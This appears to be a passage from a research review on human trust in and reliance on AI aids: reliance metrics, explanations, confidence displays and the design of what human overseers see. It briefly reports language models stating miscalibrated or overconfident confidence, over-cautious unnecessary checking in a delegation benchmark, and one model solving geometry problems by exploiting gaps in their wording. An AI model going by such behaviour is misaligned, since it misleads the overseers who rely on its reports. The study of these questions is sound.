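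The rational decision maker follows the aid in 27 of the 40 disagreements, and so does Ann. She relies on it as often as she should, but not always in the right cases, and gets 75 answers right instead of 85. Guo and colleagues call this loss of ten answers discrimination loss. Someone who always followed the aid would get 80 right. That loss of five answers comes entirely from relying on the aid too often, and Guo and colleagues call it reliance loss.

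For people who make both mistakes, the calculation needs three scores. *R* is the score of the rational decision maker, *B* is the person's actual score, and *R*(m) is the best score possible for someone who follows the aid as often as the person does. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by Δ, the amount by which *R* exceeds the better of always following the aid and never following it:

reliance loss = [*R* − *R*(m)] / Δ

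discrimination loss = [*R*(m) − *B*] / Δ

Ann's Δ is 85 − 80 = 5, so her reliance loss is 0 and her discrimination loss is 2. Like the user of the aid that was worse at night, she needs to know where the aid is weak, and trusting it more or less overall would not correct her mistake.

Scoring by results also gives small mistakes little weight. When a person and an aid are about equally likely to be right, it hardly matters whose answer the person chooses, but a simple count of errors gives a bad choice there the same weight as failing to follow a much more accurate aid.

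Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that overreliance limited the benefit of explanations. The participants did follow the AI more often than was best, but this accounted for very little of their loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision maker would have gained little by considering the participants' answers as well as the AI's.

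The rational score is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with texts. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues treat the experimental data as the full truth, so the rational decision maker can end up with perfect hindsight. For Ann, this would raise the target from 85 to 90 and hold her responsible for errors that nobody could have foreseen. Guo and colleagues also grouped similar cases, which gives a more cautious estimate, and report that the results supported their conclusions. The exact size of the discrimination loss is still less certain than its importance.

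### How well trust predicts use

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed how strongly people's trust in automation relates to their use of it. Across people, the average correlation was low, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. They also found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

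For the dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Colleen Patton (2023) reviewed studies of trust and automation use and found an average correlation of about .15 between the two, with individual results from −.23 to .71. A correlation of .15 means that differences in trust account for only about 2 per cent of the differences in use. The average is rough because the highest figure came from an experiment with six people and many of the studies contributed several correlations from the same participants.

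These correlations compare people with each other. A person's use of automation could closely follow her own trust even if she and a colleague mean different things by a rating of five. A low correlation between people is therefore compatible with Lee and Moray's model, which predicted each operator's use of automation over time from trust and self-confidence.

Patton found a stronger link between trust and monitoring, which researchers measured by how much people looked at the automation. The average correlation was −.31, meaning that people who trusted it more tended to check it less. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the figure comes from three correlations in two experiments, with 35 and 6 participants, so it needs much more testing.

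Ranes and colleagues had 17 US Army aviators each complete four simulated trials of about five minutes. The aviators managed four jobs at once and could hand any of them to automation that was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. They filled in a six-item questionnaire about their general readiness to trust automation before the trials, and the 12-item checklist after each one. Neither score predicted how long they used the automation, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they switched it on when the system suggested it. Aviators were more likely to accept those suggestions when their workload was high.

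With only 17 people, the study cannot show that trust and use are unrelated. A simple correlation in a sample that size has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so researchers would usually miss a true correlation of .15. The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, so their use did not follow its capability.

Questions closer to the behaviour may predict it better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at .425 with how often they followed its advice. The scale covered intentions as well as trust, and intentions come just before behaviour in the scheme Lee and See borrowed from Ajzen and Fishbein. The ratings still left more than four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

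Where trust does predict behaviour, higher trust may not mean better reliance. In the hotel review experiment, participants who trusted the AI more adopted more of its correct advice but also more of its wrong advice. This would happen if trust affects how often people follow advice but not how well they judge it. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so following the advice may also have influenced their trust.

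### Whether researchers need trust at all

Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, argue that researchers who want to prevent bad decisions should study behaviour instead of trust. They point to people who reported high trust in automation but still worked by hand, and to others who reported low trust but relied on poor automation when they were busy. So even a perfect measurement of someone's trust at a given moment would not show what that person was about to do. They consider compliance and reliance on silence more useful for prediction because researchers can observe them directly.

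Once someone has acted on bad advice, it is too late to stop them, so Drnec and colleagues propose looking for physiological signs of the decision that comes before the action. These signs would help only if they reliably predicted what the person did next. Like trust, they may not, and the paper offers hypotheses about this but does not test them.

Legal rules can govern the use of AI without referring to trust. *From Process to Evidence* notes that the rules imposing duties on New York lawyers who use AI do not mention it, because law regulates conduct and not attitudes.

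Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely and unanticipated situations arise. Records of behaviour show what people did with an aid under familiar conditions, but may be a poor guide to what they will do after a major update. Their trust in the aid might then be a better predictor. The low correlations do not settle this, because they mostly concern people using an aid for the task in front of them. A fair test would measure trust before an aid changed, then check whether the ratings predicted continued use better than past use did.

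Another reason to keep measuring trust, according to Patton, is that records of use would not distinguish an operator who has to depend on a system she distrusts from a colleague who is content to rely on it. The distrustful operator may find the work more stressful and check the system so often that her other tasks suffer.

Behaviour is better evidence than trust ratings of whether reliance was appropriate, provided researchers also know the right answers. Trust ratings are more useful for finding out why someone relies badly.

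### Measuring reliance outside the laboratory

Most of the evidence comes from people with little at stake. Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments that compared people's trust with what a system could do. They left out studies that only tested whether an explanation raised trust, because nobody can judge whether such a rise is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. The 96 papers they kept contained 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies. Only eight of the laboratory studies recruited experts. Raees and Papangelis found much the same in newer work, where 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices and seven simulated the AI.

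Software could in principle measure reliance while people work. Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that does this by combining each user's decisions to accept or reject answers with the user's ratings. These decisions make up about 85 per cent of the score, but accepting an answer raises it whether or not the answer is correct. The chatbot's trustworthiness score changes according to an observer's judgments, not checks of its answers. The software can therefore show a gap between the two scores but cannot establish whether a user was right to accept an answer.

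The researchers found a mistake in the design when they examined the logs. The software responded to apparent overtrust with explanations, but in those situations corrections had narrowed the gap in all six cases where they occurred. Six cases from 15 sessions are too few to show that corrections work better, but they are a good reason to test it.

For legal AI, *From Process to Evidence* proposes measuring how often lawyers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, for each tool and task. Unlike Schemmer and colleagues' rates, these do not require the lawyer to give her own answer before seeing the tool's. This suits legal drafting, because a lawyer who had to write the document first would have little use for the tool. But when she accepts incorrect output, the rates cannot show whether she would have made the same mistake without the tool.

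The second rate is also hard to measure. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the tool invented it, but nothing in a draft shows that the tool left out an important case. She would have to repeat the research to find the omission. A study that counted only invented citations could therefore report that lawyers caught nearly every error, even if they missed many omissions.

Both pairs of rates require an agreed standard of correctness. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, in which case researchers cannot determine which advice to count as wrong.

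### Language models that rely on others

Language models now work with people and other AI systems that make mistakes, so researchers have begun to test whether the models rely on their partners appropriately. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) uses 324 scenarios with three decisions each. In a typical decision, the model can delegate a job, check the partner's work, offer help or take over. Chu and Huang tell the model how the partner's performance may change and what each action costs, so they can calculate the best choice exactly, which is rarely possible in experiments with people.

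GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios, or 97 per cent. The other six models did so in 57 to 82 per cent. The models often checked unnecessarily. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models made 108 unnecessary checks, including 61 where no result could have improved a later decision.

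Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of scenarios that differed in the partner's record or behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about whether to change its choice in all 36 pairs, but it made the best choice in both scenarios in only 31. In one pair, it should have kept a basic contract after the partner succeeded and moved to a performance contract after the partner failed. It instead chose the performance contract after success and an even more protective one after failure, so its reliance moved in the right direction but was too cautious both times.

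## How explanations affect the acceptance of right and wrong advice

In the Fort Sill studies, people who learned why the aid might err relied more on both good and bad aids. That explanation described the aid in general. An AI system can also give a reason for each output, such as the part of an image that influenced it most or a paragraph of argument, which might help people see which advice is wrong. Developers have built many tools to generate these explanations but have seldom tested them with users. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025) cites research finding that fewer than 1 per cent of studies of explainable AI involve people using it.

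### Evidence or reassurance

An explanation can help people reject wrong advice if it contains something they can see is mistaken. For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT wrote an explanation supporting the false claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, so anyone who compares the two figures can see that the true share is about half.

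People can also take a fluent, detailed explanation as a sign of competence and not check it. An unchecked explanation is about as persuasive when the answer is wrong as when it is right, so it leads people to accept more of both right and wrong advice. This may still improve their results if the AI is usually right, but they are no better at spotting its errors. Researchers can tell the two effects apart with Schemmer and colleagues' two rates.

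### The cost of checking

In a 2021 experiment with questions from the law school admission test, Bansal and colleagues compared people who saw only the AI's recommendations with people who also saw explanations. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues challenged the idea that overreliance on AI is inevitable. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of doing so. In their experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the advice easy to check, and people valued easy explanations most when the maze was hard.

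Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld concluded from results like these that explanations help when they let a person verify the answer. A route drawn on a maze does this well, because checking a line for walls in its way is much quicker than finding a route. Highlighting the words in a law question that most influenced the AI does not, because the reader still has to solve the question to check the answer.

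Whether an AI's answer is worth checking depends partly on how long the check takes. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case in ten, and each undetected error wastes ten minutes of the user's time. A check that always finds the error saves one minute on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute. If the only way to check is to solve the problem from scratch, which takes three minutes, a sensible user will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the check to 20 seconds makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes two minutes to read does not. If the AI is wrong only once in 50 cases, checking saves 12 seconds on average, and even the 20-second check is not worth doing. The more accurate an AI becomes, the faster checking has to be for people to bother with it, unless its errors are very harmful.

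### The review of automation bias

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not improve decisions or stop people from accepting wrong advice. The effort people put into checking helped more.

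In one experiment, 92 radiologists read mammograms with an AI whose heatmaps marked suspicious areas. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but tended to lead to overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest. In another experiment, 41 people screened chemotherapy prescriptions with several kinds of explanation, none of which made them significantly better at spotting incorrect recommendations.

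The review attributes some failures to explanations that were too complex and others to explanations that were too simple. In an experiment on personnel selection with 1,403 people, complex explanations added to the mental effort of the task. In an experiment on prescribing antidepressants with 220 participants, explanations with little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. This diagnosis doesn't help designers much, because almost any explanation that fails can be called too simple or too complex afterwards. Fok and Weld's criterion, whether an explanation helps people check the AI's advice, is more useful. A short explanation may give people nothing to check, and a long one may take more effort to check than they are willing to make.

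Expertise should also help, because experts can check an answer faster. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, wrong AI scores cut accuracy from 80 to 20 per cent among the inexperienced and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. In another, 210 nurses and physicians assessed wounds, and those with better diagnostic skills or training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations. In a third, 40 students judging loan applications relied less on wrong predictions when the researchers gave them relevant knowledge. Experience reduces the harm from wrong advice, but the most experienced radiologists still lost almost half their accuracy.

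Romeo and Conti's review probably makes explanations look worse than they are. They looked for studies of overreliance and excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on the subject. They also did not calculate an average effect.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found much more favourable results for "transparency", the term automation researchers use for information about what an aid is doing and why. According to Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, transparency increased trust and reliance and reduced errors, both in routine work and when the automation failed. One possible reason for the disagreement is that automation researchers often show operators the raw data behind the aid's advice, which operators can use to check it, whereas many AI explanations show only which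 parts of the input influenced the output.

### Raw data behind a snowfall forecast

People can't verify a forecast before the weather arrives, but they can check whether it fits the data behind it. Short tested this in two experiments, with 208 and 163 students. The students had to decide whether to close a school, and the right decision was to close it if at least six inches of snow fell. Each student saw 20 forecasts, and following them would have led to the right decision either 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Ten of the forecasts came with raw data, shown as icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure and a map of the storm and the wind.

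In the first experiment, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, so students could not use the data to detect an error. In the second, the data agreed with the snow that actually fell, as if the forecasting program had made a mistake in its calculations. A student who read the icons correctly could therefore have caught the errors.

Students in the first experiment were less accurate when they had the data. If they were right 70 per cent of the time without the data, Short's estimate implies that they were right about 62 per cent of the time with it. In the second experiment, the data made students follow the forecast less often, but their accuracy did not improve. Students in both experiments still trusted individual forecasts more when they had the data, and about four in five preferred forecasts that came with data.

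Short thinks students misread the icons. She had not told them how many inches each combination of icons stood for, and the combinations overlapped: two signs of heavy snow could mean four to six inches, and three could mean six to eight. Checking was therefore possible but hard in the second experiment, so we would expect little benefit under the verification argument.

The comparison is also flawed because the forecasts shown with data differed from those shown without, which could account for the lower accuracy in the first experiment. Short found that students were least likely to follow a forecast of exactly six inches. A student could ignore the data, keep the school open whenever the forecast was exactly six inches, and follow every other forecast. On the forecasts Short lists, this student would be right 8 or 9 times out of 10 without the data, depending on the reliability of the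 service, but only 7 times out of 10 with the data. The raw data may therefore not have reduced accuracy in the first experiment. If the second experiment used the same forecasts, the data could even have improved accuracy there, although the two conditions came out equal.

### Pictures that support a wrong answer

A baggage screening experiment gives better evidence that the form of an explanation matters. In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 280 people check 39 X-ray images for weapons and tools with an AI's help. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. The researchers chose easy bags for the errors so that participants could recognise the AI's mistakes.

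When the AI reported an object, some participants could see a saliency map, which highlights the part of the image that most influenced the AI. Others could see two similar objects from the AI's training images, and a third group saw no explanation. People who saw similar objects with every bag agreed with the AI more often than people who saw saliency maps or no explanation.

The difference mattered most during the AI's three errors, when the odds of agreeing with it were 70 per cent lower with saliency maps than with similar objects. For example, if people who saw similar objects accepted 20 wrong answers in 100, people who saw saliency maps would accept about 7. People who saw saliency maps also made more accurate final decisions about these bags.

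The similar objects all came from the category the AI had chosen. If it mistook a belt buckle for a wrench, the screen would show two real wrenches, which might make the buckle look more like one. A saliency map shows people where to look, so they can see for themselves that there is no wrench. Wang and colleagues point out that in earlier studies where similar examples helped, people saw examples from several categories. Those would give people reasons to doubt the answer as well as to believe it. Showing examples from only the chosen category resembles the 2024 experiment in which explanations with examples made people accept more of both the correct and the wrong advice.

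Participants who saw saliency maps with every bag agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw no explanation, and were no more accurate, so the experiment does not show that the maps help people catch errors. The maps may simply not have done the harm that the similar objects did.

Participants also saw pictures only when the AI reported an object. When it missed one, both explanation groups read a sentence saying it had found nothing suspicious, which added almost no information. Wang and colleagues classed misses as the more severe error because they let a weapon through. Yet participants who had seen misses later rated the AI as less harmful, and as having more integrity, than those who had seen false alarms did. The researchers suggest that the pictures may have made the false alarms look worse, but people could also react differently to the two errors even if the AI gave no explanation.

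### Rules and confidence ratings

Researchers can also explain the rules an aid follows before people start to use it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship while an aid recommended turns to avoid collisions. The students had learned that they should normally pass behind the other ship, which meant turning right. In an earlier study with the same task, people followed only 48 per cent of correct advice to turn left. This time, the researchers added the passing rule to the aid's calculations and told the students they had done so. The students followed 61 per cent of correct advice to turn left. They followed 68 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 85 per cent in the earlier study.

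An explanation should lead people to accept more right advice and less wrong advice. Acceptance differed in this way between the two studies, but the participants were different and both the aid and the instructions had changed, so the explanation may not have caused the difference. In the new experiment, students followed 72 per cent of correct turn advice and 68 per cent of wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

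In a second experiment, half of 56 students also saw a confidence rating for each of the aid's recommendations. These students followed correct advice 76 per cent of the time and wrong advice 61 per cent, compared with 75 and 51 per cent for students who did not see the ratings. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The ratings told the students less than they could have.

| Confidence shown | Share of this advice that was right |
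|---|---|
| 65 to 69% | 59% |
| 70 to 74% | 73% |
| 75 to 80% | 100% |

The aid's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but the ratings varied by only 15. Even the lowest rating was well above 50 per cent, so a student who believed the ratings had no reason to reject any advice unless she thought her own answer was more likely to be right. The confidence display therefore did little to separate good advice from bad, and a more informative one might have worked.

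### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of such explanations on 308 American adults, who each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants did not know this. An answer could come with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

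| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave an answer without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with it more often if it was wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they helped participants tell the two apart.

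Whether sources, explanations or both work best depends on how often the model is right. If participants behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would get 69 per cent right with sources alone, 72 per cent with explanations alone and 74 per cent with both. Explanations alone would give better results than sources alone once the model was right more than about 75 per cent of the time. People might treat a better model differently, so these figures are only a guide. On these figures, though, a designer who looks only at overall accuracy could come to prefer explanations because they raise acceptance, even though they also lead people to accept more of the model's errors.

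Most participants, 189 of 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but did not open them and 19.5 per cent when there were no sources. Participants who opened a source also spent about a minute longer on the question. They chose whether to open one, so some of their advantage may have come from being more careful in general.

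The mere presence of sources can reassure people. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' confidence in their own answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. The links in this experiment were unusually good. The researchers took them from the search engine Perplexity AI and found that they led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages even when Theta's answer was wrong. Links to bad or invented sources would give people less chance to find the error and might reassure them just as much.

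Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, like the one about Brazil. Participants agreed with 70 per cent of these answers, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent and about 73 per cent when there was none. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but they barely reduced agreement below the level with no explanation. Only three questions had such explanations, so other differences between the questions may also have affected the comparison.

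Asking for more explanation does not seem to help much either. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions using ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. The participants then retried the same questions with follow-up requests, such as for a step-by-step explanation or sources. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8.

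### Step-by-step reasoning

Many language models also write out their reasoning step by step, which should give readers more places to find a mistake. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice errors in this reasoning. People who agreed with the model's conclusion tended to trust it even when the reasoning was flawed, and people with more agreement and trust detected fewer errors. The paper concludes that trust mainly reflects whether people agree with the model's conclusion, not the quality of its reasoning.

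Careful readers would also produce these correlations, because someone who notices a flaw has good reason to disagree with the model and trust it less. To show that agreement makes people careless, an experimenter would have to give people the same flawed reasoning with conclusions they already believed or disbelieved, and see whether they found fewer flaws when they believed the conclusion. Some experiments in Romeo and Conti's review make such carelessness plausible, because participants were more likely to follow advice that matched their existing views.

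Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* seldom noticed when the reasoning left out something necessary. The paper suggests that readers may fill in a missing step themselves, as they do in conversation when someone leaves a premise unstated. This is a problem for the verification argument, because a reader can check every sentence in an explanation and still miss what was left out.

Kim and colleagues note that the explanations language models give by default support the answer but do not necessarily describe how the model reached it. This need not matter when checking a single answer, since the validity of a proof does not depend on how the model found it. It matters more to someone who reads the reasoning to judge whether the model will be right next time, because a sound argument written after the fact reveals little about how the model will handle a different case.

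## Designing what a human overseer sees

Lee and See end their review with a list of tentative advice for designing "trustable" automation, meaning automation that lets people match their trust closely to what it can do. The advice applies directly to overseers, who check an AI system's outputs or actions and can reject or stop them, because most of what they know about the system comes from a screen that somebody designed.

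### Appropriate trust, not greater trust

Lee and See's first recommendation is to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Many design features raise trust without making the automation any better. They cite one experiment in which more realistic images made people rely more on a target-detection aid, and another in which detailed pictures made pilots more likely to follow advice blindly.

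Confident wording may do the same for language models. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier research in which models answering in English were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. It attributes this partly to training on human preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain.

Researchers often can't tell which kind of trust a design produces. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations. Most measured stated trust or willingness to adopt the system, and only one deliberately introduced AI errors. In that study, people's reliance fell less than their trust ratings did. A designer who looked only at the ratings would have overestimated how much more careful people had become.

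### Past performance in different situations

Lee and See advise designers to show how well the automation has performed and how its performance depends on the situation. Some older experiments support this. Air traffic controllers trusted decision aids more appropriately after training on the situations in which the aids were reliable. In a detection task, participants gave more weight to reliable sources of information when the display used brightness to show how reliable each source was.

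The accuracy of AI systems varies enough between types of question for a breakdown by type to matter. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models answer 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 67.5 per cent of the time when the folder also contained irrelevant documents. But it was right 92 per cent of the time on questions requiring two linked look-ups and only 38 per cent on those requiring five. An overseer who saw only the overall figure could spend too much time checking easy answers and too little checking hard ones.

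Only seven questions required five look-ups, so the 38 per cent is a rough estimate. Sánchez tested models, not overseers, so the claim that people would use such a breakdown well is an extrapolation from the older experiments. A performance record can also go out of date whenever a developer updates the model.

### Disclosing known limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports an experiment on whether disclosing an AI system's limits helps laypeople judge it. The 418 participants, a representative UK sample, each assessed 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma, a serious skin cancer. For each case they saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score that reflected how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. They then rated the prediction's trustworthiness and their own trust in it, and estimated its accuracy,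 all on scales from 0 to 100.

The researchers varied the introduction. One group saw no example predictions, and the others saw two. The limits group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. The table gives the average of the two trust ratings, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

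| Introduction | Trust in the predictions |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, plus the known limits | 73 |

People who knew about the limits trusted the predictions about six points more than people who saw no examples. The gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for differences such as participants' general readiness to trust AI. But people who saw one example of each kind, without the limits, trusted the predictions only two points less than the limits group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Much of the six-point gap may therefore come from the examples, and the experiment gives little evidence that knowing about the limits raised or lowered trust.

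The researchers also measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance. The limits group differed from the group without examples on some of these measures but not on others. Differences between the sets of 15 cases people saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration on average, and the introductions added about 3 per cent.

The first figure does not show that people noticed how well the AI was doing, although the paper interprets it that way. The AI's performance differed between the sets, so the distance would have varied even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70. The sets explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

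Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants did not know the correct diagnoses. They also made no decisions, so the study can't show whether disclosure changes reliance.

A person looking at a lesion cannot tell whether a small rotation would have changed the AI's answer. The disclosure therefore gave people reason to doubt the system in general, but not to doubt one prediction more than another. Disclosing a limit that people can recognise, such as poor accuracy on blurred photographs, might be more useful, but the experiment did not test this.

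A disclosed limit also has to reach the person who makes the decision. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that caveats can disappear as an analysis moves up an organisation through analysts, AI summaries and managers, even if each step is done competently. Hill offers a theory without data, but it describes a risk that the skin-lesion experiment could not capture, because the people who read about the limits also judged the predictions.

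### Showing confidence

An overseer can use a confidence rating to decide which outputs to doubt, if the rating is accurate. Developers can get a rating from a language model just by asking it for a percentage.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 90 per cent scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 per cent would average 0.1875.

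Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser would have. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models, did worst at 0.367, so an overseer can't assume that a new model's confidence is accurate.

The same percentage can mean different things depending on the model and the task. The first three rows of the table come from a chart-reading test by Sánchez. The last comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), in which Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked a model to predict whether it could solve open problems in geometry.

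| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reading charts | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading charts | 98% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5, reading charts | 89% | 97% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open problems | 62% | 10% |

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Their stated confidence is therefore most misleading on hard tasks, where overseers most need it to be accurate.

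Confidence ratings can be useful even when they are badly calibrated. The model in the geometry study solved only 9 of 87 problems, but it solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75 per cent or more (24 per cent), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7 per cent). In Lee and See's terms, its confidence had poor calibration but some resolution. A mathematician could use the ratings to choose which problems to try first, while ignoring the exact percentages. The model had also chosen the problems, keeping only those it rated at 50 per cent or more, which would tend to select the ones it overestimated.

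A model that stated 97 per cent confidence for every chart and was right 97 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its ratings would not help anyone find the 3 per cent it got wrong.

A model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four models that do not reason step by step before answering. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would later commit to an answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The probabilities the models assigned to their words, once adjusted, were more closely tied to correctness. But many companies restrict access to those probabilities, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out.

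In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how people use such displays. They asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a second saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

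Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three reliably improved accuracy. The researchers used the uncertainty scores as the methods produced them, even when the model was confident and wrong. The experiment therefore fairly tests displays a developer could easily build now, but it can't show how people would use accurate scores.

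### Intermediate results

Lee and See recommend revealing the automation's intermediate results in a form operators can understand. The display that scored each step came close to this by splitting the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. People who saw it did less checking of their own, such as searching the internet or opening the links provided. They may have felt that the display had already done this for them.

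Villavicencio and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues in which users saw the steps of a language model's workflow. Seeing the steps helped users think more critically but added to their mental load, and the people and the AI together did no better. These findings show that breaking an answer into steps is not enough, but they don't refute Lee and See's advice, which requires the results to be comprehensible.

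AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, often show users the wrong kind of detail. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approval prompts show an agent's proposed command but not what it would do to the user's files. A command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A list of the files that would change might be much easier to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts could also show whether an action can be undone. Both ideas are sensible but need testing with users.

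### Capable systems and understandable ones

Lee and See also advise designers to simplify the automation. This can conflict with improving its performance, because the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to follow. They distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which people can understand well enough to trust appropriately. If the results depend on a person knowing when to step in, a simpler and less capable system may be the better choice.

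Suppose, using invented figures, that a complex system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and its overseer, who cannot follow its reasoning, catches 5, leaving 45. A simpler system makes 90 errors, but its overseer catches 50, leaving 40. If developers cut the complex system's errors to 35, it will leave fewer errors than the simpler one even if its overseer catches none. The case for the simpler system therefore weakens as complex systems improve, unless the complex systems' remaining errors are much more harmful. Lee and See called for research on this trade-off.

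Designers can sometimes avoid the trade-off by making the output easy to check instead of making the system easy to understand. Khaitan and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, so nobody had to follow how the model found its solutions. People still had to read the statement each proof established. The model produced correct answers to two problems by exploiting conditions missing from the researchers' wording. In one, setting a number to zero left an equation that imposed no real restriction. An overseer of this system needs to see the exact statement and compare it with the intended question, which is much easier than checking the proof. Most work has no equivalent of Lean.

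### Human-like features

Lee and See warn designers to evaluate human-like features carefully, because a machine that talks like a person may lead people to expect human abilities it lacks. Language models hold conversations by default, so their designers face this problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which human-like features increased reliance.

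A human-like phrase can also make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Designers therefore have reason to test each human-like feature separately. First-person doubt would help most if it appeared mainly when the model was likely to be wrong, which again depends on how accurate the model's confidence is.

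### Asking for a judgment first

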